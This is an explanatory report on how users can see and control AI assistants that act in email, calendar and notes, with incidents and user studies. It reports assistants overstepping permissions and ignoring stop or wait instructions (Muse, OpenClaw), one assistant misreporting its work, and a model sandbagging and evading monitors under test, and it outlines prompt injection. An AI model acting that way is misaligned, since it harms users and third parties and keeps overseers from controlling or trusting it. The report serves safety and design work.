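# Controllability and transparency in AI assistants that act across email, calendar and notes

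## What are these assistants, and what do controllability and transparency mean for them?

The AI assistants discussed here are language models connected through tools to a person's accounts, where they can carry out multi-step tasks. A chatbot only replies in the conversation, but these assistants can also search the inbox, move an appointment, rewrite a note and send a message in the user's name. *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* (Shivam, November 2026) gives the typical example of an assistant asked to prepare for a business trip. It checks the flight confirmation in the user's email, finds the gaps in the calendar, researches transport and writes a schedule, without the user opening any of those applications. These newer systems plan the steps themselves, whereas earlier voice assistants mostly relied on predefined commands.

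People who manage email, calendars and notes by hand know what they have changed and can stop whenever they like. When software does the work, its developers have to give users ways to do both. Transparency is the user's ability to find out what the assistant can reach, intends to do, is doing and has done. Controllability is the user's ability to authorise, limit, redirect, stop and reverse what it does, and to withdraw its access. How far either is possible depends a good deal on how the assistant works.

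### How a request becomes an action

A single request can involve email, calendar and notes: "Move Thursday's project meeting to Friday, tell the attendees and update the project note."

Two pieces of software share this job. The model takes in text and produces text, and has no connection of its own to anybody's mailbox. The harness is the ordinary program around the model, and it holds the keys to the accounts. They take turns:

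1. The request arrives. The harness combines it with its general instructions, a list of the available tools and any relevant notes from earlier work, and passes all of this to the model as text.
2. The model produces a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names one operation and its details, such as listing Thursday's events in the work calendar.
3. The harness checks the call against its rules. It carries the call out, blocks it, or holds it behind an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny that one action.
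4. If the call goes ahead, the harness passes the operation to the calendar service, and the service returns a result: the day's events, or an error.
5. The harness adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop repeats from the second step until the model produces a closing message to the user in place of another tool call.

For the meeting, the loop would run about seven times, with one call each time. The assistant would search the calendar for the Thursday event, look up when the attendees are free on Friday, move the event and send the email. It would then search for the project note, read it and edit it. Only the calls that move the event, send the email and edit the note change something, while the other four just read information.

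The assistant has the user's whole request from the start, but it works out the plan as it goes. The model bases the second call on what the first returned, and if Friday turns out to be full, everything after that point changes. What the assistant says at the outset about its next steps can therefore only be provisional, and it becomes more definite as the work proceeds. A preview, meaning a display of an action's exact content and effect before the harness carries it out, is possible for the email only after the model has drafted it.

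The model writes the closing message ("I've moved the meeting and let everyone know"), as it does all the other text. The message may well be accurate, but it differs from an activity log, in which the harness, not the model, records the tool calls that were carried out.

Every effect on the accounts has to pass through the harness, so it is the natural place for firm limits and records. Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, uses such a limit against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the model in an email or a web page. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* (June 2026) reports that the setting blocks the outgoing network requests an attacker would need to carry stolen data away, and that a manipulated model cannot override the block. The setting does not try to catch the hidden instructions, which still reach the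 model. It also makes the assistant much less useful, because it turns off live access to connected services and all write actions. A user in Lockdown Mode could not have the assistant move the meeting.

Some assistants also operate a browser as a person would. When they do, their tool calls are clicks and keystrokes. Every call still passes through the harness, but "click the blue button" gives the user, or a program checking the call against a rule, much less information than "send this message to these six people".

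### Accounts, scopes, memory and work in the background

To connect a mailbox, the user signs in with the mail provider, which shows what access the assistant is requesting. If the user agrees, the provider issues a token, a string of characters that is used instead of the password and gives access only to what the user granted. The usual standard for this exchange is OAuth. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, written for enterprise customers, lists OAuth permissions among the foundations of ChatGPT's connections. Many products also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed as a common way for AI systems to connect to outside tools and data.

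An assistant's scope is the access it has been granted in an account. Scopes can differ a lot between accounts, even within one product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list an iCloud connection, added in October, that can find emails, catch the user up on the inbox, check the calendar and update events. A OneNote connection, in beta since September, can search, create and update notes. A user who has connected both might reasonably believe that the assistant "has access to my things", but would find it hard to say which of those things it can change.

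The scope is easily confused with a second layer of control, the assistant's own permission settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that determine when ChatGPT may read from a connected account or act in it. These settings do not grant or change the access that the provider has given. If a user chooses to approve every email before it goes out, the token can still send mail, and the harness, not the mail provider, blocks unapproved messages. If the user never granted permission to send, the provider also blocks sending, even if the harness fails.

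A language model keeps nothing from one run to the next by itself, so the harness gives the assistant a memory by saving text from earlier work and supplying it later. A stored remark that the user likes to keep Fridays free would affect how the assistant handles the meeting request, perhaps months after the user has forgotten making it. Products differ widely in how much of this saved text they let the user access, and OpenAI alone offers two quite different versions of memory.

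ChatGPT's Computer History feature turns recent activity on a Mac into summaries that ChatGPT can use. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* (2026), the feature is off until the user opts in. The user chooses which apps and websites contribute, can pause collection from the menu bar, and can clear the last ten minutes, the last hour, the last day or everything. The summaries are unencrypted plain text files that the user can open and read, but other programs running under the same user account may be able to read them too.

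OpenAI's personal assistants, called dots, give users much less precise control over what they remember. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reported in December 2026 that a user can ask a dot not to use certain information but cannot delete individual memories. To clear what a dot has retained, the user must delete the dot, and this does not remove any chats, files and memories that ChatGPT has saved separately.

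Finally, the loop can start with an event instead of a user's request. Since late September 2026, an event in a connected app, such as a new message in a channel that the user has asked ChatGPT to follow, has been able to start an automation. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* adds that if an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. A proactive action is a suggestion or operation that the assistant starts without a request for it. An automation that the user has described in advance is a borderline case, because the user did make a request, but it was old and general. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus now includes Dots* makes a similar distinction between a recurring task, which reminds the user every Friday to check the apartment listings, and a dot, which takes over the search and reports only when something matches.

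Much of this work runs on the company's computers. Shivam notes that Google's assistant, Gemini Spark, can keep working when the user's device is off. Closing the laptop, which used to be a crude but reliable way to stop a program, therefore doesn't stop the assistant.

### The products of late 2026

Four products come up repeatedly in discussions of such assistants.

Meta's Muse works through its own app and WhatsApp, and can use a browser, fill in forms and send email. It runs in a cloud environment where a separate system, Sentinel, controls internet access and sensitive actions. Google's Gemini Spark can access Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets and Calendar, and handles both single tasks and recurring schedules. Both were on the market by mid-November 2026, when Shivam compared them. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published in November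 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Its users run it on their own computers, connect the mail, calendar and file services they choose, and message it through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

OpenAI announced dots in *Introducing dots* on 29 September 2026. They can work with email and calendars from Google, Microsoft or iCloud, and with files in Google Drive. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own cloud computer and works across the apps the user chooses to connect. The same document describes rules the user can set and a separate check before a dot acts.

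Access to dots widened quickly, over about nine weeks. At launch, OpenAI offered them to adults on its Pro and Business Premium plans, but not to Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The Enterprise version was a beta that was off by default. By 2 December, when OpenAI published *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they were available worldwide, including in those European countries, on Pro, both Business plans and the cheaper Plus plan, which costs $20 a month. They were also on by default for Enterprise, so an organisation that didn't want them would have to switch them off.

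Other companies are building similar assistants from different starting points. Apple and Samsung are building them into their devices, as Siri and Bixby, while Anthropic's Claude Cowork starts with files and folders and adds connected applications and scheduled work.

### What the two requirements consist of

Transparency has four objects, and an assistant can do well on one and badly on the next.

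The first is access, meaning whether the user can find out, before asking for the meeting to move, which calendars and mailboxes the assistant can reach and whether it can only read them. This has become harder to keep track of. Since August 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to connect several Google accounts, personal and work, to the same conversation, so the user may not know which address the email to the attendees will come from. The second is intention, which is what the assistant is about to do, in outline for the task and in exact detail for the next step. The third is current activity, which matters most for work in the background. The fourth is past activity, for which the activity log is the obvious source.

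OpenAI's December update to dots added a view of what a dot is working on, what it is watching and what it has finished. Because the view covers only current and past activity, it would not show a user that the connected mailbox permits sending, or the wording of an email the dot has yet to draft.

Some records look like activity logs but don't show what the assistant did. ChatGPT's security history, introduced in September 2026, lists sign-ins, sign-outs and changes to security settings. It helps a user spot an intruder in the account, but it doesn't show which messages the assistant read while the owner was signed in. Transparency also depends on who can open the record. OpenAI's whitepaper for enterprises includes a format for app logs on a compliance platform. If only an administrator can read such a log, the employee whose calendar it concerns gains no transparency from it in the sense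 used here, however good the log is.

Controllability comes down to five operations:

- *Authorise.* The user allows a particular action, for instance by answering an approval prompt for the email.
- *Limit.* The user fixes boundaries beforehand, through the scopes granted or through a standing rule, an instruction set in advance that allows, blocks or requires approval for a class of actions.
- *Redirect.* The user changes the task while it runs ("Friday afternoon, not morning") without having to begin again.
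- *Stop or reverse.* Stopping applies to the steps still to come, reversing to those already taken. A stop button does nothing about an email that left ten seconds ago.
- *Withdraw access.* The user disconnects the account, so that the assistant can no longer reach it for this task or any other.

Existing products offer some of what is on this list. Muse and Gemini Spark ask for approval before certain actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Muse also lets users change or revoke its permissions for each application. Shivam adds that it is still hard to decide which actions need approval. This seems right, and the meeting example will show part of the reason.

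Transparency and controllability are separate properties, although a well-made product tends to offer both. Suppose an assistant keeps a perfect log but has no stop button. The user can watch the assistant move the wrong one of two project meetings and email twelve people who have nothing to do with the matter, but can't intervene. Now suppose the assistant has a stop button but no log. The user can halt it halfway through the same task, but has to check three applications by hand to find out whether the event has moved and the email has been sent. If the event has moved to Friday and nobody has told the attendees, stopping has left things worse than either finishing or never starting.

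Real products show milder versions of the same split. Lockdown Mode gives control without transparency, because it blocks the route for stolen data whether or not anyone learns that an attack took place. Dots tend to give users more transparency than control over memory. A user may find out from a dot's behaviour that it has retained a particular fact, but have no way to remove only that fact.

Controllability and transparency concern what the user can do and find out, not whether the user feels in charge. Psychologists call that feeling the sense of agency, the experience of causing and controlling an action and its outcome. A person can have either the feeling or the control without the other.

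### Three changes that differ in what it takes to undo them

A user would probably think of the one-sentence meeting request as one errand, but its tool calls differ sharply in who notices them and whether anyone can undo them.

| Tool call | Who notices | Can the user take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the calendar; look up Friday's free times; find and read the note | Normally nobody | Nothing in the accounts has changed |
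| Edit the project note | Only the user, if the note is private | Yes, by restoring the old text |
| Move the calendar event | The attendees, who see the new time | Yes, but they see the second change too |
| Send the email | Every recipient | No; a correction is a further email |

Suppose again that the assistant has chosen the wrong meeting. The user can correct the note in a few seconds, and nobody else will know. The user can restore the calendar just as easily, but some attendees have already seen the Friday slot and may have rearranged their day around it. The user can't take back the email once it has been sent. Some mail programs offer to "undo" sending, but they do this by holding the message for a few seconds, so the user is stopping the email rather than reversing it.

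Unlike the note edit, the calendar change is externally visible, meaning that people other than the user will notice it. External visibility is separate from reversibility, so a design that checks only whether an action can be undone would treat the two changes alike.

Whether other people can see an action also depends on circumstances that may not appear in the tool call. If the project note is in a shared notebook, the whole team can see the same edit. Moving an appointment that has no other attendees is private. When there are attendees, many calendar services can email them about the change, so moving the meeting may already have notified them, and the separate email notifies them again. A rule based only on the type of operation ("edits are fine, ask before sending") will therefore get some cases wrong. A single approval at the start is cruder still, because it covers both trivial and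 irrevocable changes.

Reading also belongs in the table because, although it changes nothing in the accounts, it sends the text of the note or message to the model, often on another company's servers. Withdrawing access later prevents further reading but cannot undo what has already been sent.

### The dispute between Shneiderman and Maes

Computer scientists were debating whether software should act for people long before today's assistants. In the 1997 public debates published as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland argued for direct manipulation, his name for interfaces that show the objects of interest on the screen and let the user act on them in quick, small, reversible steps, seeing each result at once. He argued that such interfaces are predictable and leave users in control of what they do and responsible for it, whereas software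 that adapts and acts on its own threatens both control and responsibility. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, whose group had built assistants for sorting mail and scheduling meetings, replied that people had too much information and too many tasks to handle one manipulation at a time, and that many users had neither the training nor the wish to try, so they would have to delegate. She saw such software as a complement to direct manipulation and accepted that users must be able to understand it and stay in control. The products of 2026 are plainly built for delegation, as she proposed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared handing work to a dot with delegating to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff", as quoted in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Yet Shneiderman's conditions still separate the easy parts of the meeting request from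 the hard ones. Editing the note can meet them, because the text is visible and the old version can be restored with a click, but sending the email cannot, because it can't be reversed. Maes's argument also has a limit, since delegation saves the user little attention if they must check every step to stay in control.

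## How do assistants end up doing what their users did not want?

People who delegate as Maes proposed can't check every step, so some mistakes reach other people before the user hears about them. In 2026 several users publicly described such mistakes in enough detail to see roughly where things went wrong. The assistants were doing ordinary work for their owners, without any attacker involved, when they mixed up destinations, acted on a permission the user had understood differently, lost an instruction or repeated a step far too many times.

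### The wrong destination

Shane Mac, chief executive of XMTP Labs, had two personal assistants running on SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. "Personal CFO" could read his bank accounts, and "Chief of Staff" was connected to his company's Slack. Then an employee sent him a screenshot from a team channel that showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project and his recurring bills. In a Wall Street Journal interview that appears in Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*, Mac said he had thought his personal and work assistants were separate.

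The assistants were only partly separate. The finance assistant had no access to Slack, but according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, it could communicate with the assistant that did, and other executives could see the report for about two hours. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, links the leak to the assistants' shared cloud computer. Mac has given two explanations that are not quite consistent. He wrote that nobody had prompted the post and that these assistants now act proactively, but in a follow-up he blamed an ambiguous instruction and said the assistant had mixed up chat groups with similar names.

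Either way, read-only access to the bank didn't protect him. PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) describes Grok's financial connections as read-only, so the assistant could not have moved any money. But each permission covers only one account, and here the information passed from an account the assistants could read to one where they could post. If Mac had been able to see everything each assistant could reach, including through the other, he might have noticed this route beforehand. An approval prompt that previewed the post and named the channel would probably have stopped it.

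Shalini Dinesh encountered a milder error when she let Muse organise her son's birthday party. Two invited children had the same first name, and Muse merged them into one guest. Dinesh could look at the guest list, so she found the mistake and corrected it.

An assistant's post can also cause harm when people act on it. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* relays a case in which a Meta engineer asked an in-house assistant to analyse a colleague's technical question. The assistant posted its answer on the internal forum without the engineer's approval, and another employee followed its incorrect advice. For almost two hours, engineers had access to company and user data that they were not authorised to see. Meta's spokesperson pointed out that the assistant had only answered a question and that the employee knew it was automated. That is a fair point, but the engineer had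 no chance to read the answer before others could act on it. An approval prompt would have provided that chance, though the engineer might not have spotted the error.

### Permissions that cover more or less than the user thinks

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. He described what happened to the Associated Press, whose report appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Within a day Muse had accepted an offer for a keyboard, agreed to a pickup and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late in the evening, Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew about none of this. The buyer waited 23 minutes, according to Narváez's *Muse, IA de Meta, reveló la dirección de un usuario*,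 and left Robb a bad rating. Muse told Robb about the failed sale only afterwards, in messages quoted in TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*.

Robb later learned that Muse had disclosed his address because of an "always allow" permission he had granted when he first let it into his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed that the assistant would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, drawing on the Guardian, reports that when Robb asked, Muse said he had entered the address as a pickup point and separately approved automatic replies, and that it had wrongly treated the two together as permission to send the address to buyers. The model wrote that explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of the cause, but it fits what Robb found out about his settings.

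Muse is supposed to ask before sensitive actions, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) also promised a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. Telling a stranger where someone lives is more sensitive than most emails, but "always allow" seems to have stopped Muse from asking. The audit trail didn't help that evening because Robb had no reason to open it. When he granted access, he needed to be told plainly what "always allow" covered. A standing rule that required his approval before his address left the account would have prevented the disclosure even if he had misread everything else.

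Robb then told Muse to stop giving out the address and asked some friends to test whether it would. According to Politis, Muse gave the address to five more people despite this instruction. David Singleton of Meta's Muse team contacted Robb and said the company was investigating. He added that in earlier reports of this kind, Muse had turned out to be following instructions and asking for permission properly. Robb disputes that this was true in his case. Meta acknowledged another error, in which Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum.

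The same behaviour can please a different user. Jatin Sandilya, who runs an insurance brokerage in New York, told Mint for a separate article that Muse had helped sell his bed and mattress by dealing with the Marketplace buyer without involving him. Whether a sale without consultation counts as a failure depends partly on what the user thought the assistant was allowed to do.

Approval rules can also be too narrow. Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, used an assistant called Instinct to look for a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. It sent her a link to approve its selection. She says she never approved it, but she then received an email confirming that she had bought a bikini, and she couldn't cancel the order. Benning had thought she could veto any purchase. In an interview carried by Mint, she said that Instinct sends approval links for credit card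 payments, and this purchase used store credit. If so, a rule requiring approval for every purchase, whatever the payment method, would have caught the order.

### A lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw to sort her email. She asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. It started clearing the inbox anyway. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her post saying that she couldn't stop the assistant from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini. Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě* reports that she sent messages including "do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but only ending the processes on the computer stopped it.

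All the evidence comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* raised the possibility that none of it was real, because it seemed strange that she never tried the word "stop" by itself, which another user said would abort the task. The episode is probably genuine, because this would be an odd mistake for a safety researcher to invent and she answered follow-up questions in some detail. Some retellings exaggerate it, however. For example, Root.cz reported that the assistant deleted everything, but in the chat the assistant wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

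Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the system condenses the earlier material, and details can disappear. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes the loss as similar to that in JPEG compression but less predictable. Yue had used the same procedure for weeks on a small "toy inbox" without trouble. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the instruction to wait was lost at that point.

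There are two reasons to be careful with this explanation. First, Yue told a questioner, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, that she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the assistant's files, but might have missed something. Second, when she asked the assistant afterwards whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just restated the rule, so the model could have given this reply whether or not the instruction had survived until the assistant moved the first email, even though the reply seems to contradict her account. The harness supplies the text for every run of the model and could have kept a copy, which Yue could have used to check whether the rule was still there.

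The controls she lacked are easier to identify. Her limit existed only as a sentence in the conversation, so it worked only if the model still had that sentence and followed it. A rule in the harness that blocked every deletion until she approved it would have survived compaction. A note in OpenClaw's memory file, where the assistant saved her limit after the incident, would also have survived, but the model would still have had to obey it. A stop control on her phone that reached the harness directly would have limited the damage.

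### Too many repetitions

Mohammed Sanjeed, an AI consultant in Bengaluru, asked Faff, a personal assistant service on WhatsApp, to book a courier. The delivery worker soon told Sanjeed that he couldn't do his job because the AI was calling every minute. Sanjeed had to escalate the matter to stop the calls, and he also ended up with bookings on three platforms and a delayed refund. Mint, which reported the case, notes that replies from such services may come from AI, human staff or both, so a language model may not have been responsible for every step.

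A loop like the one behind the meeting request can repeat an action that returns no clear result, because the model treats the task as unfinished and requests the action again. Whether this happened at Faff is unknown, but a cap on calls to the same number would have limited the nuisance whatever the cause. Sanjeed also had no way to stop the calls himself when the courier's complaint reached him. He needed to be able to see the bookings and calls in progress and cancel them.

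Root.cz mentions a second case, in which OpenClaw sent more than 500 messages to the software engineer Chris Boyd, his wife and other contacts after he connected it to iMessage. Checks that look at each action separately are poorly suited to this sort of failure, because an action that is reasonable once, such as calling a courier, can be unreasonable the sixtieth time in an hour.

### Instructions from other people

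An assistant can also act on instructions from someone other than its user, as happens in prompt injection. This attack is possible because the model receives both the user's request and the contents of incoming email as text. Developers train models to follow the user and treat email as information, but this learned distinction can fail. The model may then follow instructions in an email, which lets the sender steer an assistant that has the user's permissions.

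Root.cz cites a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer who said OpenClaw combines three dangerous properties: it can access private data, communicate with the outside world, and read unknown content. An assistant that can read and send mail has all three as soon as its owner connects it. Users cannot protect themselves just by checking the sender's name, because they may never open the message that the model has read. A log linking each tool call to what the model read beforehand would make interference from such messages easier to trace, but preventing the harm requires a limit outside the model, such as the one in Lockdown Mode.

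### What the cases say about frequency

Developers test whether models stay within what a user has authorised, but they haven't yet stopped models from exceeding it. The clearest example is described in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That scope covered everything the model had permission to do, not just its access to one account. The result can't be extended to Muse or Grok Bot, which run on other models.

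Even a low error rate adds up when an assistant does a lot. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each action is right 99% of the time, that the assistant takes 50 actions a day, and that errors are independent, so one makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one error in a day is then

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39,

or about 39%. A seven-call errand such as moving the project meeting would go through without an error about 93% of the time. To bring the daily chance of an error down to 1%, the assistant would have to get each action right about 99.98% of the time.

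Errors cluster, which the independence assumption leaves out. If the assistant picks the wrong project meeting at the start, the calendar change, the email and the note will all be wrong. In the extreme case, where all 50 actions on a given day succeed or fail together, the chance of a bad day falls to 1%, but a bad day then brings 50 errors. The average is half an error a day in both cases. Yue's inbox looks much more like the clustered case, with weeks of good results followed by hundreds of unwanted changes in one session. The calculation also weights every error equally, whether the assistant misreads a note or sends someone's address to a stranger.

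The published incidents show what can go wrong, but not how often. PYMNTS cites a Bloomberg report that Grok Bot had 418,000 weekly users in mid-September 2026, and Politis cites the Guardian's figure of 3 million downloads for Muse. Given numbers this large, a handful of published cases could mean that serious failures are rare or that most people never report them. Benning estimated that Instinct works perfectly 90% of the time, but that is one user's impression, and it may be too high because she can count only the errors she noticed.

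The published cases are also a skewed sample. Robb reviews technology for an audience, and Yue's job made her mistake newsworthy. Errors that other people can see are more likely to be discovered, because a colleague, buyer or courier may complain, whereas a wrongly archived email can go unnoticed for months. Incident reports probably omit almost all cases of delegation regret, in which the user is unhappy that the assistant acted without authorisation even though the result was good.

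## What can a user inspect, and does it help them find errors?

A record of an assistant's work helps only if the user opens it and recognises any mistakes. Meta promised Muse's users a complete audit trail, but Matt Robb learned of his failed keyboard sale only when the assistant messaged him. In experiments from 2026, people whose only task was to check such records still missed a large share of the errors.

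### What an assistant can show

| What the user can look at | Question it helps to answer | Attention it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable data | Which accounts could the assistant read or change? | A few minutes whenever the user connects an account or changes its scope |
| Plan | What is it going to do? | A short read before the task, and another each time the plan changes |
| Live progress | What is it doing now, and is it stuck? | Repeated glances away from other work |
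| Sources behind a result | Where did this time, price or name come from? | Opening the original message or page for each one |
| Activity log | What has it done? | More with every tool call |
| Stored memories | What will it take for granted about me next time? | An occasional look through a growing list |

A list of the data an assistant can reach seems easy to provide, but if it covers each account separately, the user has to work out the combinations, such as the route from Shane Mac's bank to his company's Slack.

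Plans change, so they take more attention than they seem to. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists re-planning as a design question alongside how to present the overall plan. A user who has read the first plan needs to see what changed without rereading everything.

Checking sources can take more work than the task itself. If the assistant writes that all six attendees are free on Friday, the user could open six calendars to confirm it, but that might take as much work as arranging the meeting by hand.

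Stored memories are hard to judge from a list. For example, a memory that the user likes to keep Fridays free looks harmless among a hundred others, and it matters only when the assistant rejects Friday for a project meeting. If the assistant showed the memory then, the user would have only one line to check and would see why it mattered.

### The log and the model's own account

The harness keeps the activity log, while the model writes its explanation as text that fits what came before. The two can look much the same on screen because both may be lists of steps in plain language. Writing the explanation doesn't involve checking it against the computation that led to the tool call, so the explanation can leave out something that influenced the model, such as a sentence in an incoming email, or give a sensible reason that played no part in the choice.

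The assistant's running account of its actions can also be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The account listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

An activity log might not have revealed the missing item. When an assistant operates a browser, the harness may record three clicks on an "add" button without recording whether each one worked. To catch the error, the harness would have to save the contents of the cart afterwards. Direct connections to a calendar or mailbox make such errors easier to catch, because the service returns a result that the harness can store. Even a complete log leaves out the reasons for actions, so a user can see that the assistant moved a particular meeting but not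 why the model chose that one.

People who want to know why an assistant acted often read its chain of thought, the working text that many models write before an answer or a tool call. It is closer to the decision than an explanation written later, such as Muse's account of why it gave out Robb's address. But the model writes this text too, and OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled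 for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall, and saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. The results therefore give little reason to think that an assistant will lie about a calendar change. But they do make a clean-looking chain of thought weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, especially for a user skimming it on a phone. OpenAI concluded that developers need auditing methods beyond reading the chain of thought. For work in a person's accounts, the harness's log is an obvious place to start, because its accuracy doesn't depend on what the model writes.

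### Checking a finished task

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a research assistant that can use a browser, run code and handle files. It displays a trace, the researchers' term for its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. All the participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with such assistants.

The formative study was meant to show how people check the assistant's work with the existing display. Twelve participants ran three tasks at the same time. They asked the assistant to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, make a file of all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, but the results were still wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza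 order, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

Most of the mistakes were small and easy to overlook. In six of the aquarium runs, the assistant couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The assistant also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

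Participants found the trace long and repetitive, particularly when they returned to it after doing something else. Some had doubts but didn't pursue them. One noticed that the assistant wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but trusted the result anyway. Others decided that a small error didn't matter, or changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing a first result. Even with a better model, users would still need to check whether the result was what they wanted.

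The researchers then tested three shorter displays on twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a paragraph with links to supporting screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one fulfilled, followed by the assistant's assumptions. For each display, participants judged two wrong answers and one right answer, and they could still open the full trace.

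| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each display had its own set of tasks, so some of the difference may come from the questions. The participants' reasons are more informative than the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the assistant's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it can show that the assistant visited the right kind of page without showing whether it read the right line. The specification directs attention to the result, but several participants found it hard to follow without an explanation of how the assistant reached that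 result.

In the last study, the researchers linked the specification to highlighted passages in the trace and compared this new display with the original. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Accuracy was 73% with the original display (35 of 48 judgements) and 77% with the new one (37 of 48). Judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the improvement came from mistakenly rejecting two fewer right answers.

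The new display did seem to save time. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271 with the original display. But participants who missed an error were more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. Their confidence was slightly lower, at 4.7, when they correctly accepted a right answer, so it was not a useful way to tell which acceptances were mistakes.

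All these estimates are rough because the study had so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on caught errors includes zero, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar. People would rarely do this at home.

The ticks may explain part of the false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared them by hand from the assistant's own reasoning, so a requirement that the assistant wrongly described as fulfilled got a green tick. The display was tidier than the trace but still showed the user the model's account of its own work. A tick based on a stored reply from the calendar service would at least rest on something independent of the model.

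### Errors with and without a warning

None of the wrong answers in those checking studies came with a warning. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference a warning makes. One of the researchers is Pattie Maes, who argued for delegation in the 1997 debates with Shneiderman.

They first interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI. Some deliberately skipped checks when a task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One said that an invented article in a list of references had "snapped me out of it".

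The experiment had 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, a programming language. Each completed six short tasks with an AI coding assistant. The assistant's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a silent defect, a mistake that the supplied automatic checks did not catch. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

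The researchers recorded whether participants fixed the defect, how long they took, what they typed and tested, and how confident and thorough they felt. Glasses tracked where participants looked, and a watch measured their heart activity and breathing.

Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 rated cases where they left a silent defect in place. Time spent was a better indicator of success, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Their ratings of their own thoroughness also gave some indication, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Gaze and bodily measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

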